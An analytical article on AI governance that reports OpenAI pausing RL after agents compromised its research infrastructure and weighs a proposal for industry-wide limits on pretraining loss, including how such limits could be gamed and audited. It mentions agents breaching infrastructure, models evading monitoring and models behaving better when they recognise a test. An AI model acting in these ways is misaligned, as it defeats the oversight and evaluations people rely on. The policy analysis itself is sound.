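On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs containers for training. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it paused RL on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened its research environments, searched them for weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

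OpenAI reports a sharp fall in RL compute during this period, but not all research stopped. Some work resumed under stronger controls, and other work stayed paused. Most of the RL compute used for Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra again because preliminary evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's safety framework. Astra now had to run in more secure environments. The following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class RL fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

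These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the RL compute in OpenAI's analysis:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

A restriction that cut Astra's allocation by more than half lowered the total by only about 2%. OpenAI says the pattern fits researchers moving their work to other models, and staff described doing so. The data cover only one week, and some of the work may have been less useful on a weaker model. But they suggest that restricting one model slows that model's development much more than it slows the company's research.

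### Limits based on pretraining loss

Pachocki then proposed industry-wide limits. Developers would agree not to go beyond a certain level of pretraining loss, along with other measurements, until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then agree on the next limit.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a prediction that further transformative capabilities will appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's data. OpenAI's internal model from November is already at 0.732. If the loss falls by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. The companies would therefore have to agree quickly for the first limit to apply before OpenAI reaches that range.

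Developers can measure loss before RL, so they would know they had reached a limit before they had a finished agent. Loss also accounts for improvements in algorithms, which a limit on training compute would not. Kaplan criticizes the proposal but agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Comparing companies would require a common scale. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 270, the one that splits the file into 300 tokens averages 0.90 per token, and the one that splits it into 400 averages 0.675. Only the second would have crossed a limit of 0.70. Companies could solve this by dividing the total loss by the length of the original file rather than the number of tokens.

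Kaplan's objections, which 凤凰网科技 summarises, are harder to answer. The first is that loss does not measure what RL adds. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), estimated the size of this problem using models with downloadable weights. At a fixed loss, their scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. It could slow progress by less, because companies that could no longer improve their base models would probably put more effort into RL.

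Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its model's loss look worse with almost no downside. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero. More subtly, if a company lowered the probability of one correct token in a hundred from 50% to 0.1%, the average loss would rise by about 0.06, and a model at 0.69 would appear to be at 0.75.

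Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think competent auditors could catch obvious tricks. The auditors would inspect the training data and algorithms, and might briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. Some cases would remain unclear, such as when a company has a legitimate reason for no longer training its models to predict one token at a time.

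Third, Kaplan argues that limiting only pretraining would push companies to do more RL, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. The incidents make this a serious concern, especially if Anthropic is right about the role of flawed environments. A company could reduce the danger by fixing its environments, but a limit on loss gives it no reason to do so.

Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit prevented their use. If the limit ended after a year, a company could apply a year of discoveries to its next model and soon return close to the old trend. Someone could also leak or steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also like to limit research on pretraining algorithms. Nearly every way of slowing AI has a similar problem, but they still think the time gained could outweigh the faster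 progress later.

They support Pachocki's proposal even as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. Their main doubt about its strength is that today's base models may already be good enough for RL alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could probably then build smarter ones despite the limit.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people worry about, but harder to measure. METR's time-horizon test ran out of difficult tasks within months, and models that recognise a test may behave better in it. Estimates of how much research has sped up vary too widely to set a precise limit. Loss is easier to measure but covers less, which is a good reason to use both kinds of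 limit.

Anthropic has also called for a verifiable way to pause development. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that verifying a general pause would require information about all of a company's large training runs. An inspector who checked only whether Astra's training had slowed would have seen a large fall, even though total RL compute hardly changed. Companies guard this information closely. Just by publishing its loss figures, OpenAI gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood.

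### The case against slowing down

Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and other people will train some of them to do harm. He thinks there is only a short time to secure critical systems with the best models available. Later, defenders may need powerful AI to stop rogue agents as they act, or to protect people against engineered pathogens.

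The strength of this argument depends on what defenders lack. If they need more access to current models, companies can provide it without training new ones. If attackers will soon have better models anyway, a pause by the more careful companies leaves defenders behind. The incidents also weaken the argument somewhat, because an agent good enough to defend a network can attack one by mistake. Pachocki himself says the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

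Safety research may also benefit from general AI progress. RL from human feedback and chain-of-thought monitoring both grew out of work that made models more capable, and OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will help solve alignment. A long pause could delay such discoveries. But monitoring has become less reliable as models have improved, so safety may not keep up with faster progress.

Competition puts any company that slows down alone at a disadvantage. Pachocki says OpenAI focuses on automating AI research because he believes it is the only way to remain at the frontier, though he does not think greatly speeding up this research in the near term is the right collective choice. A company that stops while its rivals continue loses influence over how the technology develops and may not make the world much safer. These objections apply much less to a limit that all leading developers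 accept and outsiders can check. Pachocki wants voluntary slowdowns to become common until shared safety standards exist, and wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.
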